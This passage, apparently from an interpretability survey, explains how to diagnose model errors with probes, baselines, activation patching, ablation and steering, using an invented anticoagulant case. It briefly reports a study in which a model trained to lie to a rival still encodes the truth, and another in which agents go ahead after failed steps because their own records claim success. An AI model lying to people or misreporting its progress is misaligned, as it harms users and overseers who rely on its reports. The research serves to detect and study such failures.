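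The correct word had the second-highest logit in 43 of the 193 late errors (22%). If the top two words always came from the six in the prompt, picking the second at random from the five remaining words would give the correct one in 20% of errors. So on these prompts the order of the logits seems to have contained little information about which of the remaining words was correct, although their exact values might have contained more.

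A different task supports the objection more clearly. Six models had to follow a variable through a Python program and report its value. When they were wrong, probes found the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values shown would have. But the probe did not beat the model's own logits in any of the six models. A researcher who had compared the probe only with the written answers would have reported a large amount of information that the models had failed to use, even though most of it was already in the logits.

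### Probes scored only on errors

Two features of the test can let a probe predict a property correctly on examples the model got wrong, even if the model doesn't encode that property. The probe's correct predictions look like knowledge the model failed to use because the model's own accuracy on these examples is zero by definition.

One problem arises in questions with two possible answers. Whenever the model is wrong, the correct answer is the one it didn't give. The decision layer determines the model's answer, so a probe trained on errors could learn to read that answer from the layer and reverse it. The probe could then be right on every error without any information about the patient.

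Training the probe on correct answers creates the opposite problem. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earned rewards for telling the truth to an ally and for lying to a rival, and it ended up lying to the rival every time. A probe was trained to read the secret bit on ally prompts, but the bit and the expected answer are always the same there, so the probe could equally well be reading the answer. On rival prompts, where the two are always opposites, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit, and therefore $1 - 0.006 = 0.994$ for the expected answer. The low score on the secret bit thus doesn't show that the lie had replaced the truth inside the model.

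When Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival prompts together, they reached an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit on the same hidden states. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, the bit was linearly readable, although the first probe had made it seem unreadable.

This affects the test for misencoding described earlier, which trains a probe on notes the model answered correctly. If the correct answer in those notes is paracetamol for every patient on an anticoagulant and ibuprofen for everyone else, a probe at the answer position can learn to read the chosen drug. Applied to the man with the sore knee, it would output "no anticoagulant" because the model is about to answer "ibuprofen". The researcher would then diagnose a misencoding that may not exist. The researcher can reduce this risk by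 including patients who take no anticoagulant but should still get paracetamol, for instance because of a stomach ulcer, or by probing the medication line instead. If that line comes before the question, its hidden states can't depend on the answer to that question.

Reporting the probe's accuracy on correct answers next to its accuracy on errors also helps, because a probe that just reverses the model's yes-or-no answer scores 100% on the errors and 0% on the rest. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, on questions whose answers go against common sense, the probe was right about 97% of the time and the models' stated answers about half the time. Reading or reversing those answers would also have been right only about half the time, so the probe was not just doing either.

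The other trap arises when the prompt shows only a few possible answers, say $K$. A probe that detects which words appear can then guess correctly with probability $1/K$, however large the vocabulary. If the model's wrong answer is also one of the words shown, a probe that rules it out can guess correctly with probability $1/(K-1)$. With $K = 2$ this is 100%, as in the yes-or-no trap.

Given this, the 2% baseline used by Karim and colleagues looks far too low. Their main task shows two values, and the filler repeats only the wrong one. Their other task gives a single key three values in turn and asks for the first.

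| Task | Filler tokens | Probe accuracy on wrong-candidate errors | Guessing among the values shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 73.9% | 50% |
| Two keys | 512 | 39.0% | 50% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 35.4% | 33% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 12.4% | 33% |

The right baseline depends on the claim. All four results are well above 2%, the chance rate with 50 options, so the decision layer carries information about the correct word. But that information could be little more than a record of which words appeared in the prompt. The probe must at least exceed 50% accuracy in the two-key task to show that the model encoded which word belonged to KEY1. Only the result at 256 tokens is clearly above 50%. With two options instead of 50, Fano's expression for 73.9% accuracy falls from 2.32 nats to 0.12, out of a maximum of 0.69.

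Even the 73.9% has other explanations. The competing word appears a dozen times or more in the prompt, while the correct word appears once and always comes first. A probe could pick the rarer or earlier word without using the link between the word and its key. It could also rule out the word the model is about to output.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) designed a similar task with better controls. Each prompt pairs eight entities with eight tasks, and the question can be about any of them, so neither position nor frequency reveals the answer. They compare probe accuracy with a baseline of $1/8$, or 12.5%, instead of the 4% that corresponds to their pool of 25 task words. On the errors of 14 models, average probe accuracy was 19.6 points above that 12.5% baseline (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). For Qwen2.5-3B, which Karim and colleagues also probed, accuracy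 was 21.8%, which is more than five times 4% but less than twice 12.5%.

The second control keeps the list of pairs the same and changes only which entity the question is about. A probe that only detects which tasks appear, or which came last, would give the same prediction for all eight questions and be right on one of them, or 12.5%. The probes' predictions instead changed with the question, and their accuracy was on average 37.1 points above that baseline. This is good evidence that they read the link between entity and task. But the control covers all questions, including those the model answers correctly, so it doesn't prove that the probes also read this link when the model answers incorrectly.

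If the model's wrong answer is one of the eight tasks shown, ruling it out would raise the baseline on errors from 12.5% to $1/7$, or 14.3%. Twelve of the 14 models are above the first baseline, and 11 are still above the second. Ravulapalli and colleagues also corrected some errors by steering towards the probe's reading, which is more direct evidence.

If the answer requires a calculation, the probe may be doing the calculation itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered the true result of an arithmetic problem more than 90% of the time, even when the model's own answer was wrong. A flexible probe could in principle read the two numbers from the hidden states and learn to combine them. According to the paper, this is unlikely because the probes predicted the result accurately only in the deeper layers, while the original numbers should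 be available much earlier. This argument makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because later layers might store the numbers in a form that makes the calculation easier for a probe.

### Agents that trust their own records

In one case involving AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the correct information seems to be missing from the model's score as well as its answer. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied small decision models that choose an agent's next action in one pass through the network. The input contains the goal, the agent's record of what it has done, and an observation of the current situation. In one example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi and the agent has recorded that it succeeded, but the screen shows Wi-Fi as off. The model gave a probability of 0.65 to stopping.

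The researchers built matched inputs that differed in whether the last step had worked, whether the record listed it, and whether the record claimed success. They used text descriptions of real phone screens, simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). The next table covers the three open models they tested in all three settings. The AUROC columns measure how well the model's own score or a probe distinguished successful steps from failed ones when the record claimed success for both.

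| Setting | Went ahead after a failed step | AUROC of the model's score | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 84–96% | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Household tasks | 80–97% | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| Shopping | 53–100% | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

The record contains the same claim in both cases, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting optimistic wording. They also couldn't succeed by reversing the model's answer, because the test included both steps that had worked and steps that had failed.

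In the household and shopping tasks, the probes' perfect scores are not very impressive, because failed steps leave obvious traces in the text, such as "Nothing happens", and a classifier that saw only the text also reached 1.00. Failures are harder to spot in the phone task, where a text classifier reached 0.59 across all inputs and the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80. The phone results are therefore the best evidence that the models had extracted useful information about the screen.

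Changing the cutoff was enough for Qwen3-0.6B, but it mostly isn't for these models. On phones, the best cutoff for the model's own score gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on successful and failed steps) of only 0.59 to 0.63. Using the probe to block unsupported decisions raised balanced accuracy to 0.71 to 0.73. For decider-4b, one of these models, a screen showing that the step had worked raised the probability of declaring the task complete by a relative 5% or so, while merely listing the step in the record tripled it.

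Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the record takes over. They replaced decider-4b's hidden state at the answer position, one layer at a time, with the state from a matched input, and measured how much of the difference in the decision this reproduced. On phones, replacing the state after layer 24 of 32 reproduced 60% of the screen's effect but only 25% of the effect of the record's claim. By layer 30, the claim's figure was 62%. So the screen's influence reaches the answer position earlier, and the record's influence grows in the last layers. These percentages cover only pairs in which the change noticeably affected the decision. Such pairs may be unusual, because the screen's average effect was tiny.

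The published comparison still doesn't rule out Ravulapalli and Chadha's objection. On phones, the models choose among twelve operations, but the score in the table is the probability of only one, declaring the task complete. A failed step might instead affect how the model ranks the other eleven, for example by making a second tap more likely than a scroll. Training a decoder on all twelve logits could test this. The probes also performed best at 55 to 75% of the network's depth, so a high score there doesn't show that the evidence was still readable in the decision layer. If it wasn't, these errors would be transmission failures, even though a probe could read the correct information a few layers earlier.

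## Testing whether the model uses the property

To find out whether the answer depends on the anticoagulant, the researcher has to change the model's internal representation of it, disturb the rest of the computation as little as possible, and see whether the answer changes in the expected direction. The researcher can remove the representation, replace it with the corresponding one from another prompt, or strengthen it.

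### Removing, replacing and adding the fact

Removing or adding the property requires a direction that represents it. The researcher averages the hidden states of notes about patients who take an anticoagulant, does the same for matched notes about patients who don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The direction $v$ is this difference scaled to length 1. A probe's weights also give a direction, but it is often a worse guide to what to change because the weights also serve to cancel noise.

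To remove the property, which researchers call ablation or erasure, the researcher gives every patient the same component along $v$ and lets the model run on from there:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - a)\,v$$

$a$ is the average component over a balanced set of notes. Some studies set $a$ to zero, which is simpler but may produce a state that no real note would. In the invented case, the logit margin is −1.5 with apixaban in the note and −3.5 without it. If this direction carries the whole effect, and the effect is proportional to the component, removing the component should lower the margin to about −2.5. A fall of that size would show that the model needed the component to reach −1.5, so removal tests necessity.

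The model answers "ibuprofen" with or without the information about the anticoagulant. That information pushes the model towards the right drug, paracetamol, so removing it can only increase ibuprofen's lead. The test therefore has to measure the margin between the two drugs' scores. Counting changed answers makes more sense on notes that the model got right, where removal may change "paracetamol" to "ibuprofen".

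*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. The same-word notes "stopped cetirizine, takes apixaban" and "stopped apixaban, takes cetirizine" suit this well. The researcher runs the second note (the donor), saves the state at the end of the medication line after, say, layer 16, and inserts it at the same place while the model reads the first note (the recipient). The share of the difference that the patch reproduces is

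$$r = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

where $m$ is the logit margin. If the margin falls from −1.5 to −3.1, then $r$ is 0.8, and most of the property's effect on the answer passes through that state. Patching in the other direction tests sufficiency, because it shows whether the state from the apixaban note is enough to raise the margin of a patient who takes no anticoagulant.

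The two tests can give different results, for example when the model stores the fact at two positions. If either copy is enough, removing one changes nothing, but adding one has the full effect. If both copies are necessary, removing one eliminates the effect and adding one does nothing.

Steering adds the direction at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha g v$$

The number $g$ is the usual gap between the two groups of patients along $v$, so $\alpha = 1$ moves a typical patient without an anticoagulant to where patients with one usually lie. For the man who already takes apixaban, it encodes the fact at about double its usual strength. These are invented results for all the interventions:

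| Intervention | Margin before | Margin after | Written answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the property from the apixaban note | −1.5 | −2.5 | ibuprofen |
| Patch "no anticoagulant" into the apixaban note | −1.5 | −3.1 | ibuprofen |
| Patch "anticoagulant" into the other note | −3.5 | −1.9 | ibuprofen |
| Steer the apixaban note with $\alpha = 1$ | −1.5 | +0.5 | paracetamol |

Only steering changes the written answer, but it is the weakest evidence about how the model normally works, because it shows that the model would respond to a stronger signal than the note produces. The other three tests show how much the signal contributes at its ordinary strength.

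Patches are informative only at intermediate layers or at a subset of the positions. Replacing the starting vectors at every position is the same as giving the model the donor's note, and replacing the decision layer copies the donor's answer. In both cases $r$ is 1, whatever the model does in between.

### Controls

Almost any large change to a hidden state will change some answers, so the intervention needs a control. The simplest is to repeat it with random directions, changing the state by the same amount as the original intervention did. Using the same number of directions isn't enough, because in a space of several thousand dimensions a state has almost no component along a random direction, and removing that component barely changes it. A stricter control uses a direction for another property, such as the patient's sex, found by the same method.

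*Causal Tongue-Tie* shows how much the choice of control matters. It tested Qwen2.5-7B by removing, at layer 27 of 28, the direction along which the states for paired questions ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?") differed most. This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96.3%, over 30 pairs. Removing a random direction changed the difference by 0.7%. But removing a direction derived in the same way from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, so the method itself may account for part of the effect.

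The 96.3% figure is also less surprising than it looks, because removing the direction in which two states differ most, just before the output, makes the states similar and so makes the predictions similar. A different method, designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to read the correct label, reduced the difference by only 21.6%. Much of the difference between the paired questions may therefore have had little to do with the label.

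Shifting the state along the direction by up to two standard deviations had no detectable effect on accuracy. Replacing the whole state with one from a matched question corrected 24 of 42 errors (57.1%), more than the paper's random-state control did. But this late in the network, the replacement probably copies over most of the answer to the matched question. Because the questions are yes-or-no, copying answers unrelated to the original question would correct about 21 of the 42 errors.

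A positive control tests whether the procedure can detect an effect. If writing "allergic to ibuprofen" in the note raises the margin sharply, patching the states over those words should raise it too. If it doesn't, the patch is in the wrong place or the code has a bug, and finding no effect of apixaban isn't evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The researcher also has to check whether the intervention causes new errors. A steering vector that makes the model recommend paracetamol to everyone will correct every error about anticoagulants, so the test set needs patients for whom ibuprofen is right. Questions unrelated to painkillers, such as how old the patient is, help show whether the model can still use the rest of the note.

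Later layers can hide the effect of removing a component by compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when they removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. It sometimes overshot, adding back more than the head had originally contributed.

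Part of this repair comes from the final rescaling step. Removing a head's contribution can shorten the vector, and the model then scales it back up to the standard size, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. A small drop in the margin after removal can therefore understate how much the component contributed in the normal run. One remedy is to hold the later layers' outputs at their original values and measure the margin again. The difference shows how much the later layers reacted.

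Patching along a single direction has a further problem, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Suppose the states contain a direction $p$ that records whether the patient takes an anticoagulant but has no effect on anything later. A perpendicular direction $q$ would raise the score of paracetamol, but its value is the same for every patient, so it normally plays no part in the choice. A researcher looking for a direction that works might settle on a mixture of the two, $v = (p+q)/\sqrt{2}$. If donor and recipient differ by $\delta$ along $p$ and not at all along $q$, patching along $v$ adds

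$$\big(v \cdot (h_{\text{donor}} - h)\big)\,v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,(p + q)$$

to the recipient's state. The patch has changed the component along $q$, which never varies in real notes, and the answer changes because of it. The result looks like proof that the model uses the anticoagulant, but the researcher has opened a pathway that the model wasn't using.

Patching more directions at once doesn't necessarily help, because a larger set can contain the same pair. Replacing the whole vector avoids this version of the problem, because $q$ then takes the donor's value, which is the same as the recipient's. When replacing the whole vector isn't precise enough, the researcher can test $p$ and $q$ separately and check whether every component of the patched state stays within the range seen in real notes.

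### Patient gender in OLMo-7B

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied patching to a medical problem. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to write short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. Women made up 94% of the invented patients with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis. In US studies, the figures for real patients are about 76% and 64%.

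To find where the model encodes the patient's gender, the team ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP's output at the word "Male" in each layer. They then inserted it in the same layer at one token of the request for a patient description. They measured the effect by the *rewrite score*,

$$\frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the word "Male" before the patch and $p_*$ the probability after it. The score is the share of the possible increase that the patch achieves. If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.5. Averaged over six diseases, it was highest for a patch in layer 18, in the middle of the network, at the last token of the disease's name.

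The patch in layer 18 didn't change the gender of the described patients for either disease. When the team doubled the inserted output, every patient became a man. The text remained fluent, as measured by a second model's ability to predict it, which hardly declined. In the example the team prints, the diagnosis and most of the medical history stayed the same.

Race was harder to change than gender. Patches had an effect in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but no single layer gave as much control as layer 18 did for gender, even with stronger patches. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better, so the model probably encodes race in a more distributed way.

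The need for double strength has several possible explanations. Other layers may also have written "female" at the word "sclerosis", and a single male contribution of ordinary size couldn't outweigh them. In that case, layer 18 is one of several layers that contribute to the normal computation. The saved output may also have been a poor fit because it came from a bare four-word sentence. Or the doubled vector may have pushed the state beyond its normal range and activated a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Fluent output doesn't rule out this last explanation, since text can be fluent and still describe the wrong patient.

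Double strength isn't always necessary. In another experiment, the team took the output at "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, and inserted it at normal strength into a request for a patient with colon cancer. The share of women rose from 8% to 96%. This donor came from the same request with only the disease changed, which suggests that a better-matched donor helps. But an equally well-matched donor, "prostate", still had to be scaled up to make the patients with multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis male, so matching can't be the whole explanation.

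The inserted signal is enough to control gender when it is strong. Removing the gender component from layer 18 would better test how much the model's ordinary preference for women depends on that layer. A researcher could set the component to its average and see whether the share of women among patients with multiple sclerosis falls from 94%. Increasing the strength of the inserted signal in small steps would also help, because a response that grows steadily from zero fits ordinary use better than one that appears suddenly at twice the normal value.

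Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether gender affects a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. This time they replaced the whole hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the state from "The patient is Male" or "The patient is Female", again at double strength. They used a similar method for race.

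| Comparison | Difference in predicted risk, patched | Difference when the prompt states it |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.50 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white patients | 8.25 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The right-hand column helps check the strength of the patch. For gender, the doubled patch had about the same effect as writing the word in the prompt. For race, it had nearly twice the effect, which may mean that the patch was too strong. But the result varied so much across the four wordings of the question that the gap could be noise. Doubling also works differently in this experiment. Each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, so doubling the whole state mainly halves the relative weight of what later layers add.

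With apixaban, the researcher hopes to find that the answer depends on the property, but here that dependence may be the fault. Women receive diagnoses of depression more often than men, so gender is relevant to the risk, but a hospital may not want two patients with identical records to get different assessments because of gender. The interventions measure only whether the model uses a property. Before calling the result an error, the researcher has to settle the medical and ethical question of whether the model should use it.

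### When patching changes nothing

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reports the opposite result, in which an answer is readable but patching suggests the model doesn't use it. The study asked three vision-language models whether particular objects were in a picture and collected 200 errors from each. It then applied the logit lens to a range of middle layers at the end of the prompt. An error counted as having a readable answer if the correct word was the top token in at least one of those layers.

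| Model | Errors with a readable answer | Errors corrected by patching one layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 0 of 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | at most 1 of 50 |

For each error, Zhang patched in a hidden state from another question that the model had answered correctly, and counted how often this corrected the error. The two questions always had opposite correct answers, so that the patch couldn't simply copy the right answer across. The paper concludes that the readable signal isn't causally active.

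The choice of donors makes this null result almost uninformative. Suppose the model answers "no" to a question whose right answer is "yes". The donor is then a question that the model correctly answered "no", so the inserted state pushes towards the error that the recipient is already making. The answer stays "no" whether or not the model uses the state. A better test would patch the same donors into questions that the model correctly answered "yes" and count how often the answer changes to "no".

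The answers readable in the middle layers are doubtful as well. According to the paper, when the model wrongly said "no", the middle layers favoured "yes" in 95 to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly said "yes", they favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. The middle layers would produce this pattern if they leaned towards "yes" whatever the picture showed, and they would then match the correct answer whenever it was "yes". (For Qwen, the paper's error counts imply 18 of 42 instead of fewer than 5%, so the lean may be weaker there.) When Zhang added the middle-layer scores to LLaVA's final logits, 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers became "yes" and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers became "no", but a constant push towards "yes" would have the same effect.

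Patching single attention heads gave one exception. In InternVL3, replacing the output of one head in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. As controls, patching a different head in the same layer corrected none, replacing the output with zeros corrected 5, and replacing it with random noise of equal size corrected 7. The head's location clearly matters. But the donors carried the wrong answer, so the patch should have conveyed that answer rather than corrected errors. Disruption is therefore at least as likely an explanation as transferred information. The comparison with noise fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

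Even with suitable donors, a null can have several causes:

| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the property | Rule out the causes below and show that a positive control works |
| Another copy of the property does the same job | Patch several positions or layers together |
| The patch is in the wrong place | Repeat it across layers and positions |
| The change is too small to alter the answer | Measure the margin and raise the strength in steps |
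| The sample is too small | Report the largest effect the data allow |

A result of 0 in 50, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1%. For the man with the sore knee, the second and fourth causes are the most likely to mislead. The word "apixaban" may appear in both the drug list and the doctor's letter, so patching one leaves the other intact. The matched note has a margin of −3.5, so no patch from it should produce "paracetamol", however much the model uses the property.

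Researchers can also test whether a model uses a property by changing the input. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. On 83 pictures, probes on the image encoders of six models distinguished the blurred version from the original with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answer changed in only 2 to 11% of cases. The paper attributes this to information being lost between the encoder and the output. However, Zhang selected these pictures because blurring them barely affected the predictions of one of the six models, so the low rate of changed answers is partly due to the selection. Detecting blur is also easier than reading the answer from the picture, and if the object is still recognisable, the answer shouldn't change.

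### The layer that works and the layer that failed

Dai and colleagues chose donors that could push the model towards the right answer. They used the card-selection tasks in which an attractive decoy card had changed the model's choice from right to wrong. They replaced the altered task's hidden states with the original task's at every prompt position, then let the model answer. As a control, they used states from an unrelated task with a different solution.

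These are the shares of valid answers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 99 tasks with four cards:

| States replaced after | Original task as donor | Unrelated task as donor |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 (the first layer) | 95.96% | 0% |
| Block 24 | 87.88% | 0% |
| Block 27 | 3.03% | 2.02% |

The unrelated donors are an important control because they would have looked effective under a less strict measure, such as whether the model avoided the decoy. On tasks with eight cards, it did so in 92% of cases after a patch from the original task at block 24, and in 63% after a patch from an unrelated one. Disturbing the states was often enough to make the model less likely to choose the decoy, but not enough to produce a valid combination.

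Dai and colleagues warn against concluding that the error begins around block 25, where replacement stops working. Replacing every prompt position after the first layer is nearly the same as giving the model the original cards, which it is already known to solve, so the success of that replacement doesn't show where the model goes wrong on the altered task.

A successful patch at block 24 is consistent with the error starting at almost any block. If the error began in block 10, the patch overwrote it, and if it would only have begun in block 30, the patch may have prevented it by removing the decoy that triggers it. A successful patch shows that the states at that point can still determine the answer, and that the donor's states lead to a good one.

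The failure at block 27 probably reflects how the model produces its reply, a short structured text in which the chosen cards come after several other tokens. The team replaced states in the prompt but not in the reply, so the reply's positions could still attend to the altered prompt in every layer up to the patch. If they take in most of the relevant information in blocks 25 to 27, a patch after block 27 comes too late, wherever the original mistake was made. In other models, the cutoff differed. Patching stopped having an effect about 60% of the way through Gemma-3-4B but still had one at 85% in InternVL3-8B.

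Some of the information about the cards also appears to move from the image positions to the text positions. With four cards, replacing only the image positions after the first layer gave the original donor an advantage of 96 percentage points over the unrelated one, while replacing only the text positions gave none. By block 24, the advantages were 37 points for the image positions, 36 for the text positions and 88 for both together, so the model was drawing on both. Patching only the image positions at block 24 would therefore underestimate how much the answer depended on the cards.

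The method works only on errors for which a correct donor exists. In a set of 1,000 pairs with four cards, the decoy caused 145 errors, but in 481 pairs the model was wrong both with the decoy and without it. Those 481 failures may have a different cause, and researchers can't use these patches to study them. Likewise, if the model reading the apixaban notes recommends ibuprofen to every patient with a painful knee, the researcher has no matched note that ends in "paracetamol" and has to measure shifts in the margin instead.

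## Turning the results into a diagnosis and a repair

For the man with the sore knee, the researcher now knows what probes read over the medication line and at the answer position, and how far the margin moves when the anticoagulant changes. This table matches patterns of results to diagnoses, assuming that the probes passed their controls:

| What the tests show | Diagnosis | What to try |
|---|---|---|
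| Over the medication line, probes read "no anticoagulant" | Representation failure (misencoding) | Rewrite the note before the model answers, or train on histories with stopped and switched drugs |
| Probes read the right value over the medication line but not in the decision layer | Transmission failure | Restate the fact next to the question |
| Probes read the right value in the decision layer, but patching it doesn't move the margin | Decision failure: no effect | Train on the choice, or add a separate check |
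| Patching it moves the margin the right way, but ibuprofen still leads | Decision failure: outweighed | Strengthen the signal, or move the cutoff between the two drugs |
| The answer depends on the property, but the model fails the question about the rule | Missing medical knowledge | Put the guideline in the prompt |
| Probes read the right value, but neither the patch nor its positive control moves the margin | No verdict | Move or widen the patch until the positive control works, then repeat the test |

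The diagnosis should start by checking whether the model knows the medical rule. If it never learned that NSAIDs are dangerous with anticoagulants, information about apixaban can reach the decision layer without changing the margin between the two painkillers, which looks exactly like a decision failure. Writing the rule into every prompt removes the ambiguity between a missing rule and a decision failure.

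Two other patterns are easy to misread. A property that reaches the answer position too late can look like a decision failure, so the researcher should try back-patching before diagnosing one. If no probe finds the property in the decision layer, but the margin still shifts between notes that use the same words and differ only in who takes apixaban, some of the information must have arrived in a form that the probes miss.

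### Dividing 200 errors

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model recommends an NSAID to 200 patients who take an anticoagulant, although every prompt contains the rule. A probe with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 reads the anticoagulant in 150 of these errors at the drug's token and in 90 at the answer position, in the decision layer. After correction for the probe's own mistakes, the shares are

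$$\frac{0.75-0.05}{0.95-0.05} \approx 0.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.45-0.05}{0.95-0.05} \approx 0.44$$

So the model encodes the property in about 78% of the errors and carries it to the decision layer in 44%. That makes roughly 22% of the errors representation failures (44 errors), 33% transmission failures (67) and 44% decision failures (89). With 200 errors, sampling alone makes each share uncertain by about 7 or 8 percentage points either way.

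The 44% is an upper limit on decision failures, because it includes errors in which the property arrived too late. The subtraction that gives 33% also assumes that whenever the property was in the decision layer, the drug's token encoded it too. Suppose that in 20 errors the model missed the drug's name but inferred from the irregular heartbeat that the drug was an anticoagulant. Then only 12% of the errors are representation failures and 43% are transmission failures. Comparing the two probe readings for each error will show whether such cases are common.

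The larger worry is that the researcher measured the probe's error rates on notes that the model handled correctly. Here is how the split moves if the probe does worse on the errors:

| Probe's rates on the errors | Representation | Transmission | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| True-positive rate 0.80 at both positions | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| True-positive rate 0.60 at the answer position only | 22% | 5% | 73% |
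| False-positive rate 0.20 at both positions | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| False-positive rate 0.30 at the answer position only | 22% | 55% | 23% |

If the probe misses more cases at the answer position, the estimated number of transmission failures falls almost to zero, and if it raises more false alarms there, transmission failures become the majority. The same 150 and 90 readings could therefore lead a developer either to restate the drug list or to retrain the model on the choice. It's worth measuring the probe's miss and false-alarm rates separately at each position, on notes as similar as possible to those the model got wrong.

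The rates also matter when treating errors individually. At the measured rates, about 84 of the 90 errors flagged at the answer position carry the property. If the false-positive rate were 0.30, only about 44 of them would.

### Rewriting a note that the model misreads

If the model encodes the wrong value, clearer wording may help. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases, each in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money worries and the other by family and tradition. The clinical version of one case stated that the patient had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the patient's version, the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits", and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

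In the repair, each model rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary alone. This corrected 56.8% of the cases that a model had got right in the clinical voice but wrong in a patient's voice. It also made 19.8% of the previously correct answers to patients' accounts wrong. Average accuracy on those accounts rose only from 54.7% to 58.6%, because the new errors lowered it by about 11 points. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking barely changed their accuracy on these accounts.

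The hallucination case looks like misencoding, but Singh and colleagues recorded only answers. The models may have encoded the denial correctly but given more weight to the striking word "phantoms". The rewrite would help either way, since it removes the word. Rewriting also adds a risk, because the models sometimes invented plausible details, and the second step can't check them against the original account.

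### Restating the fact

Karim and colleagues tested restatement on their two-key task by repeating the correct pair every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model already answered 99.9% of prompts correctly with only 128 tokens of filler, so restatement reduced the longer task to one it could already do.

Karim and colleagues describe the original errors as failures to use information that was available at the last step, which would make them decision failures. But the success of restatement fits a transmission failure at least as well. They probed the model only with 256 and 512 tokens of filler, so the decision layer may no longer have encoded the right word at 1,024. Their code includes two useful controls, an irrelevant statement in the same format and a statement of the wrong value, but the paper reports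 neither.

Restatement can also fix problems other than distance. In a more natural task with notes and multiple-choice options, it raised Gemma-2-9b-it's accuracy from 33% to 100% with no filler. It failed once, when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was asked for the first of three values after 2,048-token stretches of filler and accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer replying with a word from the list. That may be part of the reason, but even with the restatement, the correct word trailed another candidate by 1.35 logits on average.

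In these experiments the researchers supplied the true answer. A hospital would need a way to find the fact first, such as a program that extracts the drug list. Ravulapalli and colleagues instead restated whatever a probe read from the model's hidden states. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 33.0). Restating a wrong fact in the same format lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the content mattered. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained the most, going from 27.9% to 68.7%. This is puzzling, because the probe in the paper's main probing experiment found the right answer in only 13.8% of that model's errors. The probe in the restatement experiment must have been much better, or the restatement helped in some other way.

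The approach may work badly for drugs that a patient has stopped taking. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that a probe did little better than guessing on Pythia-1.4B's errors when a later instruction in the prompt replaced the original fact. A repair based on that probe would mostly restate wrong information. Writing the replacement rule into the prompt didn't help either (22.1% correct with the rule, 24.9% without).

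### Strengthening the signal

If the decision layer encodes the property but something outweighs it, the researcher can try steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with copies of Pythia-1.4B from different stages of training, again with six entities and six tasks in each prompt. The researchers pushed the hidden state away from the model's wrong answer and towards a target, which was the correct task, the task that a probe read from the hidden state, or a random direction of equal size. These are the numbers of errors corrected:

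| Training step | Errors | Correct task as target | Probe's reading as target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

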